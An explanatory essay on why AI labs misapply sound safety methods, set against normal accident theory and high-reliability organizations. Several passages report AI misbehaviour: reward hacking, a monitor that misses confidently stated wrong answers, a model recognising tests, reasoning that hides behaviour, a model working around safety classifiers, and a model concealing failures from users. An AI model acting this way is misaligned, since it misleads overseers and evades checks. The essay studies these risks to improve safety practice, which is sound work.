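# Organizational error and normal accidents at AI labs that have working alignment techniques

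## What it means for a sound safety method to be misapplied

An execution failure in AI safety is harm or loss of protection that occurs because a company misapplied, skipped or switched off a sound safety method it had available. The companies at issue are frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. Much AI safety research looks for alignment techniques, which are methods for making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, or for finding out whether it does. These techniques protect people only if a lab's staff and software apply them to the right model with the right settings. Accident researchers have long studied failures to use sound methods properly in nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight, and AI labs disclosed several cases of their own in 2025 and 2026.

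### How a lab builds and releases a model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculations. The strengths of its connections, called weights, determine what it does. A training process adjusts the weights in stages, rather than engineers setting them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes these stages.

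Staff first collect and clean text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. During pretraining, a neural network learns patterns from this data over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but which the lab has not yet shaped into an assistant. Safety work starts before then, with data filters that are supposed to remove harmful content, dangerous technical knowledge and any test questions the lab wants to keep unseen. If someone runs a filter on the wrong folder, the material it was meant to remove stays in the training data.

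Post-training turns the base model into something a customer can use. One of its main tools is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a numerical reward, and the training software changes the weights to make high-scoring behavior more common. The reward reflects human raters' preferences for some tasks, while software can check the answer for others, such as mathematics or programming. Either way, the model learns to do what the rule rewards, which may differ from what the designers intended. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model collects the reward without doing the task as intended. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes two defenses: reviewing the training tasks for loopholes before training starts, and automatically monitoring the model's attempts during training.

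Many current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. This improves performance on hard problems and gives developers text to check, where a plan to cheat on a task sometimes appears. Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model's chain of thought is a complete account, but even a partial one is useful. Developers have to train carefully to keep it useful, because if the reward depends on the written reasoning, the model can learn to omit whatever lowers the reward while continuing the behavior it no longer mentions.

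Labs test a model both during and after training, and usually publish the results with the model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes tests on several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Some tests used a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because testers learn little about how much a model knows about viruses if it refuses to answer questions about them. Testers therefore have to choose the right snapshot and version for each test and keep track of which ones produced each result.

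Release adds another layer of controls. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. The public can use Fable, which has additional safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted users can use Mythos, where some of those blocks are looser. The two products therefore differ in the software around the model and the list of people with access, and somebody has to configure both. After release, the lab relies on monitoring. During internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's monitors caught the model working around safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content) or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs they covered.

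Internal use is easy to overlook, because a lab's own staff often work with a model before any customer does. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a warning from the research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning that in many cases labs have not put safeguards in place for internal use. Outsiders can hardly check this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies systems that companies use only internally as a particular gap in public knowledge.

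Labs use several of these measures together. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a strategy of "defence-in-depth", in which developers combine safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that a single failure does limited damage. Using more safeguards also creates more opportunities for people to make mistakes.

### What counts as an execution failure

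A failure at a lab belongs in this category when three conditions hold:

1. A sound method existed. Used as its designers specified, it would have prevented the harm or revealed the danger.
2. The lab had the method. Its staff knew of it and could have used it in time.
3. The lab lost the protection through the way it applied the method: wrongly, too late, only in part, or not at all.

A safety method can be misapplied even if no harm results. A lab that forgets to switch on a monitor for a week has gone without protection for that week, even if the model behaved perfectly. *Overview of medical errors and adverse events* makes the same distinction in medicine, separating errors from injuries because an error may or may not hurt the patient. The definition of "sound" also matters more than it seems to, and there is a separate dispute over how much clumsy handling a method must withstand to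 qualify.

The vocabulary comes from research on human error, in which the psychologist James Reason used "error" for a planned action that does not go as intended and "mistake" for a plan that was itself wrong. *What do family physicians consider an error?* recounts that the American medical report *To Err Is Human* later counted both as errors, distinguishing errors of execution from errors of planning. Hospital studies such as *Prescribing errors by junior doctors* use "execution failures" for the acts of individuals who deal directly with the patient or the system. At an AI lab it makes more sense to look at the whole organization. An engineer who misunderstands a rule and then follows that misunderstanding flawlessly has made a mistake in Reason's sense, but the lab has still failed to carry out a method it had.

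Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT means "chain of thought") applies the term to AI labs in this organizational sense. Redwood, an AI safety research group, lists parts of development that must go as planned. Evaluations must measure behavior that training has not optimized. Monitoring must cover all important traffic, since a capable model might find and exploit a small gap. Security around the weights must hold everywhere, because thieves look for the weakest point.

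A method can fall short even when a lab uses it exactly as intended, and such failures need a different remedy from misapplication. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use, based on its internal activity, though the effects on behavior had so far been modest. If a model behaves well because it has recognized a test, testers who followed every instruction may still draw the wrong conclusion. Similarly, when Anthropic tried the monitor used during Mythos Preview's training on a set of known reward hacks, it reliably flagged about 90% of them. Among those it missed was a trick in which the model states a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepts it. Nobody had misconfigured the monitor, and closing the gap would take a better monitor rather than more careful staff. But a lab that knows of such a gap and still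 treats a clean result as proof is misapplying the method, because interpreting a result is part of applying the method.

Misapplication is also different from deliberate misuse, such as when a criminal asks a model for help with a break-in or an employee sabotages a training run. The two can occur in the same incident. If the criminal succeeds because an engineer left a filter off, the missing filter is an execution failure even though the criminal acted deliberately.

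Execution failure is hardest to distinguish from a knowing decision to take a risk. The difference is whether the people entitled to accept the risk knew they were accepting it. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", and explained that recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Even if the release was unwise, the company chose it openly and published the downgrade. *The interrelatedness of error prevention and error management* draws a similar distinction between errors, which are unintended, and violations, which are deliberate. Inside a company, though, a single act can be both. Suppose an engineer turns off a slow monitor to meet a deadline and tells nobody. The engineer acted deliberately, but the company never decided to do without the monitor, so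 for the company it is an execution failure. If the executives had known what the monitor covered and agreed to drop it, it would have been a decision, good or bad.

### An invented case, from leak to release

A hypothetical lab worries that its coding model hides failures from users. Its test team writes 500 scenarios in which a program breaks and the model can cover this up. The current model does so in 12% of them. The scenarios are for testing only, so the team puts a canary string in every file. This is a unique sequence of characters, and the data filter throws out any file that contains it.

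Some months later, another team is building training tasks to encourage honest reporting. It finds the scenarios in a shared folder, thinks they are excellent, and converts 300 of them to its own format. The conversion script drops each file's header, which contains the canary string, so the filter runs as usual and finds nothing. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for owning up in those 300 scenarios, and the model gets very good at doing so in similar situations.

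The test team, which doesn't know about this, runs its 500 scenarios on the new model and finds that the rate of cover-ups has dropped from 12% to 1%. The managers who decide on release see a chart of the drop, take it as evidence that the problem is solved, and cut back human review of the model's code. But customers' projects look little like the scenarios, and on those projects the model hides its failures about as often as before. The lab releases the model with the flaw still in it and with fewer people checking for it than the old model had.

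All three conditions hold. Holding back test questions is a sound method, the lab had it, and a conversion script undid it. The error was hard to notice because it produced a good result. If the broken test had reported a disaster, engineers would have quickly looked for a bug, but people rarely investigate good news. The managers were the last people who could have caught the error. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends treating safety evaluations as scientific experiments and asking what they measured and which claims that supports. This test mostly measured how the model handles scenarios it had practiced on. A few dozen newly written scenarios would probably have exposed the error.

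Anthropic calls this hazard Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. For Mythos Preview, the company used canary strings to keep public test sets out of training, and it reports that it built no copies or near-copies of its alignment tests as training material. It also separates the data it uses to fix a problem from the small test it uses to check the fix, and it holds back its audits and monitoring as a further check that developers are not allowed to tune against. The further check is needed because developers who keep adjusting the training until a score improves may fit the model to the test, even if the model has never seen the questions.

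Leaks of test questions into training data are well documented for tests of ability. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment on four public base models and 20 standard tests. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, let it keep writing past its answer, and checked whether it produced other questions from the same test with their official answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, including, in one case, a typing error in the original. When the researchers gave zero credit for every leaked question, ERNIE's average over all the tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, dropping it from first to last among the four models. Two of the others lost only 1.3 and 1.5 points, so developers can evidently keep most test questions out of training.

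The experiment is an imperfect parallel to the invented case. It concerned tests of ability, where a leak makes a product look better than it is, whereas a leak in a safety test could hide a danger. Finding the test questions in a model's output also does not show how they got into the training data, so the leaks may have been careless or deliberate. But the experiment does establish that test material gets into the training of current models on a large scale, and that the resulting scores can make a model look excellent.

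### Where the idea entered AI safety writing

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, June 2023) counts a lab's own organization as a source of catastrophe in its widely used scheme, which sorts the dangers by cause. Malicious use is the intentional cause, and an AI race, in which competition pushes companies and countries to cut corners, is the structural one. Rogue AI, meaning systems that escape human control, is internal to the technology. Organizational risks are the accidental cause. This category is broader than execution failure, since it also includes leaked or stolen models, too little spending on safety research, and managers who suppress internal warnings. It would also include a lab that never had a sound method.

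Hendrycks and colleagues' central claim was that catastrophic accidents can happen without competition or ill intent. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, when the space race with the Soviet Union had largely faded. Three months later, an ill-prepared night shift at the state-run Chernobyl power plant mishandled a safety test. In 1979, a procedural failure and poor maintenance at a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk led to an accidental release of anthrax that killed at least 66 people. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that accidents should be expected in AI too, because nuclear engineers still have them despite working from well-established theory and testing their components to extremes. AI developers understand their systems far less and work to looser standards. The paper also claimed that accidents in complex systems are inevitable, drawing on the sociologist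 Charles Perrow, who called such accidents "normal".

The cases show that a disaster can happen without competitors or malice, but they are weaker evidence that it can happen without pressure. The same source describes a culture at NASA in which keeping up the pace of launches took priority over safety, and an organization can put itself under that kind of pressure without a competitor. Chernobyl is also not a pure case of good methods badly applied, because the reactor's design was itself flawed. And a few famous cases, chosen because they were disasters, cannot show how often such failures occur.

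Their example from AI is small but fits the definition well. OpenAI researchers were training a language model to give helpful, uplifting responses when they accidentally flipped the sign of the reward during a code cleanup. The researchers had a sound method, but with the sign flipped, training pushed the model toward whatever the scoring rule rated worst. Overnight it began producing hateful and sexually explicit text. Anyone who read the output could see that something had gone wrong, while the managers in the invented case had less evidence of a problem.

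In its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that the errors posed no significant safety risk in a model of that ability, but that the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models.

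## Why Perrow held that accidents are unavoidable in some systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems, rigor cannot prevent every serious accident. He formed this view while studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and developed it into a general theory in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. If the theory is right and applies to frontier labs, more rigor could make a catastrophe rarer but could never rule one out.

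### What happened at Three Mile Island

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* gives the sequence of events. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Without that water, the steam generators could not carry heat away from the reactor, so it shut down automatically. Pressure in its cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water poured out as steam.

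A light in the control room indicated that the valve was closed. Perrow explained in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that the light showed only whether the controls had sent the valve a signal, not the valve's position. The operators also had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. They judged it by the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer, which was high and rising, so they concluded that the reactor had plenty of water. They had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, since that could damage the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. The core overheated, and more than half of it melted. Very little radiation escaped, and the NRC reports no detectable health effects.

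*Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia article by Perrow, traces the accident to four failures: the pumps, the valve, the misleading light, and emergency pumps working against valves that maintenance workers had closed two days earlier. A *Book Review* of *Normal Accidents*, written for a university course, adds that all four failures occurred within 13 seconds, and that a repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have revealed the closed valves. In Perrow's view, the operators could easily have handled any one of the failures alone, but the combination produced a situation that nobody in the control room understood.

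The same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators also cut back the emergency water. Their reactor was running at only 9% of capacity, and they found the open valve before it did any damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to warn every plant with this equipment. Staff were slow to pass the memo along. When a colleague finally caught the responsible manager at the water cooler, the manager said something like there was no problem. The company sent out the warning after the accident at Three Mile Island, nineteen months after the engineer wrote the memo.

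Perrow didn't think this was an execution failure, though it looks like one because the company had the right instruction and didn't deliver it. He pointed out that the NRC was receiving about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and that only hindsight showed which of them deserved attention. Some of the manufacturer's experts had opposed the memo because they feared the overfilled pressurizer more. When another plant followed the new instructions a few months later, they proved dangerous, and the experts revised them again.

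Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, disagrees with Perrow and argues that management failures, especially in passing on information, readily explain the accident. The precedent at Davis-Besse supports him. Besides the people who investigated it, an engineer at another utility had described the same dangerous sequence on paper in 1977, so the interaction could be foreseen. But Perrow was right that an organization can have the crucial warning and no good way to pick it out from thousands of others.

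### Complexity, coupling and the chart

Perrow's theory depends on two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines them more plainly than Perrow did. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to interact in unplanned sequences that people either cannot see or cannot immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, each part has strong links to many others, so a change in one quickly affects the rest. Loosely coupled systems can absorb a failure without becoming unstable.

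Perrow lists signs of each property. In a complex system, parts sit close together, share connections and feed back into one another, and operators rely on indirect information. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex. An assembly line is "linear", the opposite of complex, because a breakdown in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. In a tightly coupled system, work cannot wait, steps must follow a fixed order, and the only substitutes available are those the designers planned for. A university is loosely coupled because it can find another teacher for a class or reverse a bad decision next term.

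Because the two properties can occur separately, Perrow arranged systems on a chart with four cells. Some of his examples are:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research and development firms |

The dangerous systems are those in the top-right cell, which are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that small failures will always occur because nothing people build or run is perfect. Designers add alarms and backups to deal with them. In a complex system, though, two or more small failures can combine in a way that no designer anticipated, get past those safeguards and mislead the operators. Tight coupling then spreads the damage before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow called the result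 a normal accident, or system accident. By "normal" he meant that the possibility is built into the system, even if the accident is very rare.

Training can't prevent every accident, because operators can practice only for those that someone has thought of. Three Mile Island had one or two thousand valves, and its staff expected to find one or two in the wrong position from time to time. With 1,000 valves, there are 499,500 possible pairs of misplaced valves and about 166 million sets of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, but no one can test them all. Adding safeguards can't prevent every accident either, because each safeguard adds parts that can interact with other parts.

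Perrow also argued that such systems need both central and local control. Because they are tightly coupled, events move fast and only the top levels can see the whole system, so control has to be central. But they are also complex, and only the people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults, so they need local control too. He doubted that an organization could have both at once. Where an accident could kill hundreds of people or contaminate large areas, he therefore recommended abandoning the system, shrinking it sharply, or redesigning it to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

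Perrow applied the label "system accident" more sparingly than many who cite him. He wrote that Challenger, Chernobyl, the gas leak at Bhopal in India and the Exxon Valdez oil spill did not qualify, because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues cited Challenger and Chernobyl alongside his theory, but by Perrow's account both were ordinary, preventable failures, which he considered far more common than system accidents. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that a theory covering so few accidents gives policymakers little to work with.

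### Sagan's near-misses

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near-misses in the American nuclear weapons system. This was a hard test for the theory because the system's members had strong reasons to avoid mistakes, strict military command, and generous funding. If any organization could prevent accidents through discipline and effort, this one should have. Sagan compared Perrow's theory with the more optimistic view of researchers who study high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious failures.

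Several of his cases come from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear. This set off an alarm at an air base in Wisconsin that wrongly indicated war might have begun. Pilots rushed to their aircraft, and an official had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators detected a satellite near Cuba just as someone inserted a test tape simulating a Soviet attack. They reported that an attack was under way, and the mistake became clear only when no explosion followed.

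Sagan concluded that common sense, Soviet restraint and luck had done more to prevent war than the safety system had. He also added to the theory by finding, as Perrow recounts, that rivalries among the many organizations involved had made training ineffective and often kept them from learning from accidents.

But nobody launched a weapon in any of these cases. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), point out that a reader can take the same record as proof that the world was lucky or that the system was well defended. Every near-miss contains both an error and something that stopped it, and a count of near-misses cannot settle which was more typical. It helps to ask whether whatever stopped the accident was there for that purpose and would work again. The official on the runway might meet that test, if checking an alarm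 was part of his job. The false missile warning meets it less well, because only the absence of an explosion ended it.

Luck of this kind can last a long time. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 domestic releases of toxic chemicals over 20 years that could have been as deadly. According to Perrow, they killed fewer people because the other conditions for a catastrophe, such as the wrong wind direction and a crowd nearby, were missing. By Anthropic's account, the limited ability of Mythos Preview kept the company's own errors from mattering much, and a stronger model would not offer that protection.

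### What Leveson and her colleagues found wrong with the theory

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies system safety, and her co-authors agree with Perrow that complexity and tight coupling raise risk. But they write that he never properly defined coupling, and that he explained complexity mainly through a long list of examples. Engineers distinguish several kinds of both complexity and coupling, which need different protections.

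Perrow also assigned each industry to a single cell of his chart, although coupling depends on how engineers design a particular system. He classed space missions as tightly coupled, but spacecraft designers deliberately keep their designs loosely coupled. Air traffic controllers similarly divide the sky into sectors and keep planes far apart so that they have time to correct mistakes. Leveson and colleagues suspect that Perrow generalized from American nuclear power, where one basic reactor design had long been standard.

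Their next objection is that accident rates don't match the chart. Aircraft and nuclear weapons are in the dangerous cell, yet commercial flying is remarkably safe and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining ranks much lower and has always been dangerous. The objection is weaker than it looks because Perrow predicted where system accidents would occur, and he expected mines to have plenty of ordinary accidents. The critics also cite oil refineries and chemical plants as dangerous examples of manufacturing, a low-risk category on the chart. But Perrow listed chemical plants separately, among the complex and tightly coupled systems. A fair test would count only system accidents, which is difficult as long as the definitions remain vague.

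The most damaging evidence is Perrow's own concession, in a footnote to his book, that he might have judged some systems' coupling from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. If so, the chart partly assumes what it is supposed to explain. He saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity" without better concepts and new data. Perrow cites a later study, by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker in 1999, that measured complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry and supported his theory. This is the right kind of test, but it covers only one industry.

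The claim that accidents are inevitable also rests on a narrow view of what engineers can do. According to Dulac and colleagues, Perrow considered only one way to make a system safer, adding backups. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material, separate parts that don't need to touch, or install an interlock that makes a dangerous action impossible. They can even limit harm without predicting its cause, for example by putting lifeboats on a ship.

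Perrow would have agreed with some of this. He recommended simpler and looser designs himself, and he observed that almost all systems that started out in the dangerous cell had since moved out of it. The practical disagreement is therefore narrower than the word "inevitable" makes it sound, and is mainly about whether a given system can be simplified with tradeoffs its owners will accept.

### Safety as a control problem

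Leveson and colleagues argue against thinking of accidents as chains of broken parts. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander crashed although every component worked as specified. Its landing legs normally produced a brief false signal when they unfolded. The software registered this signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. Backup legs or engines would not have prevented the crash.

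They describe safety instead as a matter of control. Each system has constraints that it must never violate, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Controllers, who may be people or programs, enforce these constraints by giving commands and receiving feedback. Each controller also relies on a model of what is going on, and accidents often follow when that model is wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, acted reasonably for a plant with a closed valve and a full reactor vessel, but the valve was open and the vessel was losing water.

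Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such problems in advance. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They turn each hazard into a constraint, map who controls what, and ask when each command would be unsafe. Finally, they work out how an unsafe command could be given.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a generic frontier lab whose staff use an AI agent to write code. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably check, reverse or stop the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. One hazard it identifies is a mismatch between a lab's safeguards and its model's real abilities. The corresponding constraint requires the lab to detect the mismatch and then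 strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. An order to shut down the agent is unsafe if it arrives after the damage. That could happen even if every tool works, because the approval procedure takes too long or the alert is waiting in a queue.

Using other methods, they found that published safety frameworks from the major developers name someone who can expand a model's use, but describe the power to pause or restrict it without naming who holds it. They also found that one set of policies inside the lab shapes the agent's permissions, the engineers' coding standards, the review of new code and the monitoring, so relaxing those policies little by little weakens all the protections together. Reviewers may also read the agent's explanation of its code before the code itself, and then merely confirm what the agent said it was doing.

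Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they identified places where a lab could fail but did not show that any lab has failed there. A company may well have named someone internally who can order a pause. Their analysis of gradual drift also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, which might not hold if a model deliberately evades its monitors. Still, they found specific weaknesses that a lab could fix and that Perrow's chart would not have revealed.

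### Where a frontier lab belongs on the chart

Researchers already apply Perrow's theory to AI as a whole. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, write that it implies severe incidents are inevitable over time in complex systems such as general-purpose AI. This omits the theory's other condition, tight coupling. It also repeats the habit of giving an entire technology a single classification, even though the parts of a lab differ too much for that.

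Much of a lab's work belongs with the universities and research firms at the bottom right of Perrow's chart. A team can repeat an experiment or postpone a paper without setting off a chain of failures. Training a model is more deeply complex, because all of the model's behaviors depend on the same weights, and training it for one task can change how it acts in another. No management decision can remove that complexity. But a training run is easier to stop than a reactor. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat that operators must remove for days after a shutdown, while a halted training run does nothing further and engineers can go back to an earlier snapshot. Training is therefore loosely coupled by nature, as long as someone notices the problem before the lab uses the model.

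Labs choose to make shared training infrastructure tightly coupled. If several projects use the same data filter or scoring code, a mistake in one file can affect all of them the next time they run. A lab could instead give each project its own tested copy and update the copies one at a time, but this would require more maintenance, and useful corrections would spread more slowly.

When a lab uses an existing model to write or grade training material for the next one, the first model's faults can pass to its successor. Months may separate the two models, which gives the lab time to act, but the connection is hard to see. This reuse therefore adds complexity more than it tightens coupling. Carlucci and colleagues describe a similar loop in a lab's software. As an agent contributes more of the code, tests and documentation, its habits become the standard by which reviewers judge its later work.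 The lab can instead keep a set of tests and examples written only by people, though it would have to pay for them.

Fast release tightens the coupling further. A new model can replace an old one overnight, while the monitors are still set up for the old one's behavior. Nothing technical prevents a lab from adjusting the monitors first, but a lab that waits can fall behind its competitors. Even so, rushing may save less time than managers expect. When Leveson and colleagues modeled NASA's program to return people to the Moon, trying to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because hurried work had to be redone. It also made the design much less safe. This result came from a simulation, and AI development may respond differently to pressure.

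AI agents working inside the lab come closest to Perrow's dangerous cell. They act faster than people can follow, which is part of why they are useful. But the lab decides whether an agent's code can enter its systems before the monitors have examined it. In the setup Carlucci and colleagues studied, monitoring took place after a session ended, so a warning could arrive when the code was already in use. Holding the code back until the check is complete would loosen the coupling but add some delay. Such a delay doesn't help once someone has copied a model's weights out of the lab, because the lab cannot get them back.

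How loose the coupling is in practice also depends on who may stop the system. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues explain that this works because aborting is almost always safe, so the sailor doesn't need to know what is happening elsewhere. Stopping a training run is similarly safe, so a lab could let any engineer do it. Shutting off a model that customers rely on can itself cause harm, so that decision needs someone who can see the wider consequences and is available at any hour.

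## How some organizations run hazardous technology with very few failures

Perrow doubted that an organization could combine central control with freedom for the people closest to the equipment. In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that seemed to do both. They chose the American air traffic control system, the Navy's aircraft carriers, and Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility that ran a power grid and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they relied on close observation because they did not yet know enough to write a useful questionnaire.

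La Porte and Paula Consolini, in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (1991), pointed to air traffic control and aircraft carriers as hazardous operations with very few accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), put a typical carrier deployment at 8,000 to 10,000 landings over six to eight months, or dozens a day on a short, moving runway. On the Carl Vinson, a newer carrier, nobody could recall a reportable incident in the first 70,000 landings.

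### What the researchers saw on the carriers

The 1987 paper is mostly about how a young and inexperienced crew ran a ship with very few failures. Nearly the whole crew changed about every 40 months. They coped by training continually, so a typical officer was doing one job while teaching it to juniors and learning the next. Written procedures recorded past errors and ruled out actions that had ended badly, but crews learned how to run the whole ship smoothly only by practicing at sea.

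Overlapping checks caught many of the mistakes that remained. When a plane lands on a carrier, it hooks a cable, and a machine called an arresting engine stops it. Separate teams must set each of the ship's four arresting engines by hand for every plane's weight and speed. Too heavy a setting can tear the hook off, and too light a setting can let the plane roll into the sea. Two stations repeated the settings while as many as a dozen people around the ship listened, ready to object if anything sounded wrong. By April 1987 planes had landed on the carrier Enterprise 250,000 times, which took about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error. The researchers put the rate of serious uncorrected errors across the fleet at about one in a million. That estimate relied on the memories of experienced crew, and nobody recorded the errors that a listener caught in time,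 so it can't show how often people made mistakes.

Authority shifted in ways that surprised the researchers. Despite the Navy's steep hierarchy, officers planned the next day's flights by arguing with one another, and a senior officer seldom had to settle the matter. In an emergency, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions. Every sailor on deck had both the right and the duty to stop flights on seeing a danger. Sailors could safely report trouble early because they weren't punished if they turned out to be wrong, and they were often publicly congratulated if they were right.

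All of this took a long time to develop. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, accidents destroyed 776 US naval aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. These counts aren't adjusted for fleet size or flying hours, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

### Five habits and a fire that escaped

The psychologist Karl Weick joined the Berkeley group early on. He and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed the research into five habits. Their book *Managing the Unexpected* (2007) illustrates the habits with an organization that lacked them. In May 2000, a crew in New Mexico lit a planned fire on 300 acres to clear away fuel for wildfires. The fire escaped, burned 48,000 acres and 235 homes, and did about $1 billion of damage.

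Weick and Sutcliffe call the first habit preoccupation with failure, which means treating any small lapse as a sign that something larger may be wrong. The burn went ahead even though four planned fires nearby had escaped in the previous two weeks. A lab with this habit would investigate a monitor that had stopped working even if nothing bad happened while it was off. It would also look for hidden failures. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), published by the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, a former ExxonMobil engineer compares these to a flat spare tire, which a driver may not notice until it is needed. To find such failures, a lab could test its monitor every day on known examples of bad behavior and treat each unexpected miss as an incident.

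Reluctance to simplify is the habit of distrusting a convenient label or number. The leader of the burn had rated its difficulty on a scale of 1, 2 and 3. He should have used one of 1, 3 and 5, which would have shown that the burn was too complex for him to lead. He applied the scale as instructed, but someone had posted the wrong one online, and nobody at the five federal agencies involved had noticed. This was an execution failure by the agencies. When a score improves sharply, as when the invented lab's rate of cover-ups fell from 12% to 1%, a lab with this habit would look for other explanations before anyone showed the chart to the managers who decide on release.

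Sensitivity to operations means knowing what is happening on the front line now, not just what was planned. At 3 a.m. the burn leader asked for a fresh crew, and the dispatcher told him to wait for a supervisor who started at seven. Later that morning, officials argued over who would pay. Before approving a release, managers at a lab could check a live display of which filters and monitors are running on which models.

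The fourth habit, commitment to resilience, means expecting errors and giving people the means to contain them. A lab could keep earlier snapshots of a model ready, rehearse withdrawing the model, and leave some engineers unassigned so they can respond to incidents. In a short article on the same ideas, Weick and Sutcliffe also suggest rotating people between positions so that several people can do each job.

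Finally, deference to expertise means that the person who knows most decides, whatever their rank. The dispatcher deferred to an absent supervisor instead of the man watching the flames. But people at the fire may also have deferred too much, because a famous firefighter was present and others may have assumed he would spot any problem. A lab could let the engineer who understands the reward code stop a training run, but still have someone else check that engineer's changes.

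A disaster can illustrate the habits, but it can't show that they would have prevented it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this research to AI and warns against treating a safety culture as a part that a company can install. Culture affects which precautions people consider possible and legitimate, but someone still has to carry them out, for example by building the display of running monitors and keeping it accurate.

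### The conditions they worked under

These organizations also had advantages that most companies lack. The ones that matter most for a comparison with frontier labs are a well-understood technology, agreement on goals, ample resources and outside scrutiny.

La Porte and Consolini wrote that people in high-reliability organizations had "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their work, while Weick and Sutcliffe write that such people understand their systems incompletely. The carriers suggest how both could be true. Nobody on board knew every task the ship needed, but the crew understood what a wrong setting on an arresting engine would do. A lab understands its models in much less detail. The former ExxonMobil engineer points out that safety engineers usually have years or decades of failure data and detailed causal models of their equipment, while frontier labs have benchmarks.

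The technology was also stable. Leveson and colleagues note that air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years, and that carriers had seen only a few major changes in nearly 75 years. By comparison, Anthropic reported on the safety of two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Sonnet 5, in April and June 2026. Carriers went through a more turbulent period after 1946, when jets, angled decks and new landing systems arrived and crews had to work out the procedures at sea. Around that time, in 1954, the Navy lost 776 aircraft. Frontier labs today have more in common with the Navy of that period than with the one the Berkeley team visited, and they may not have decades to improve.

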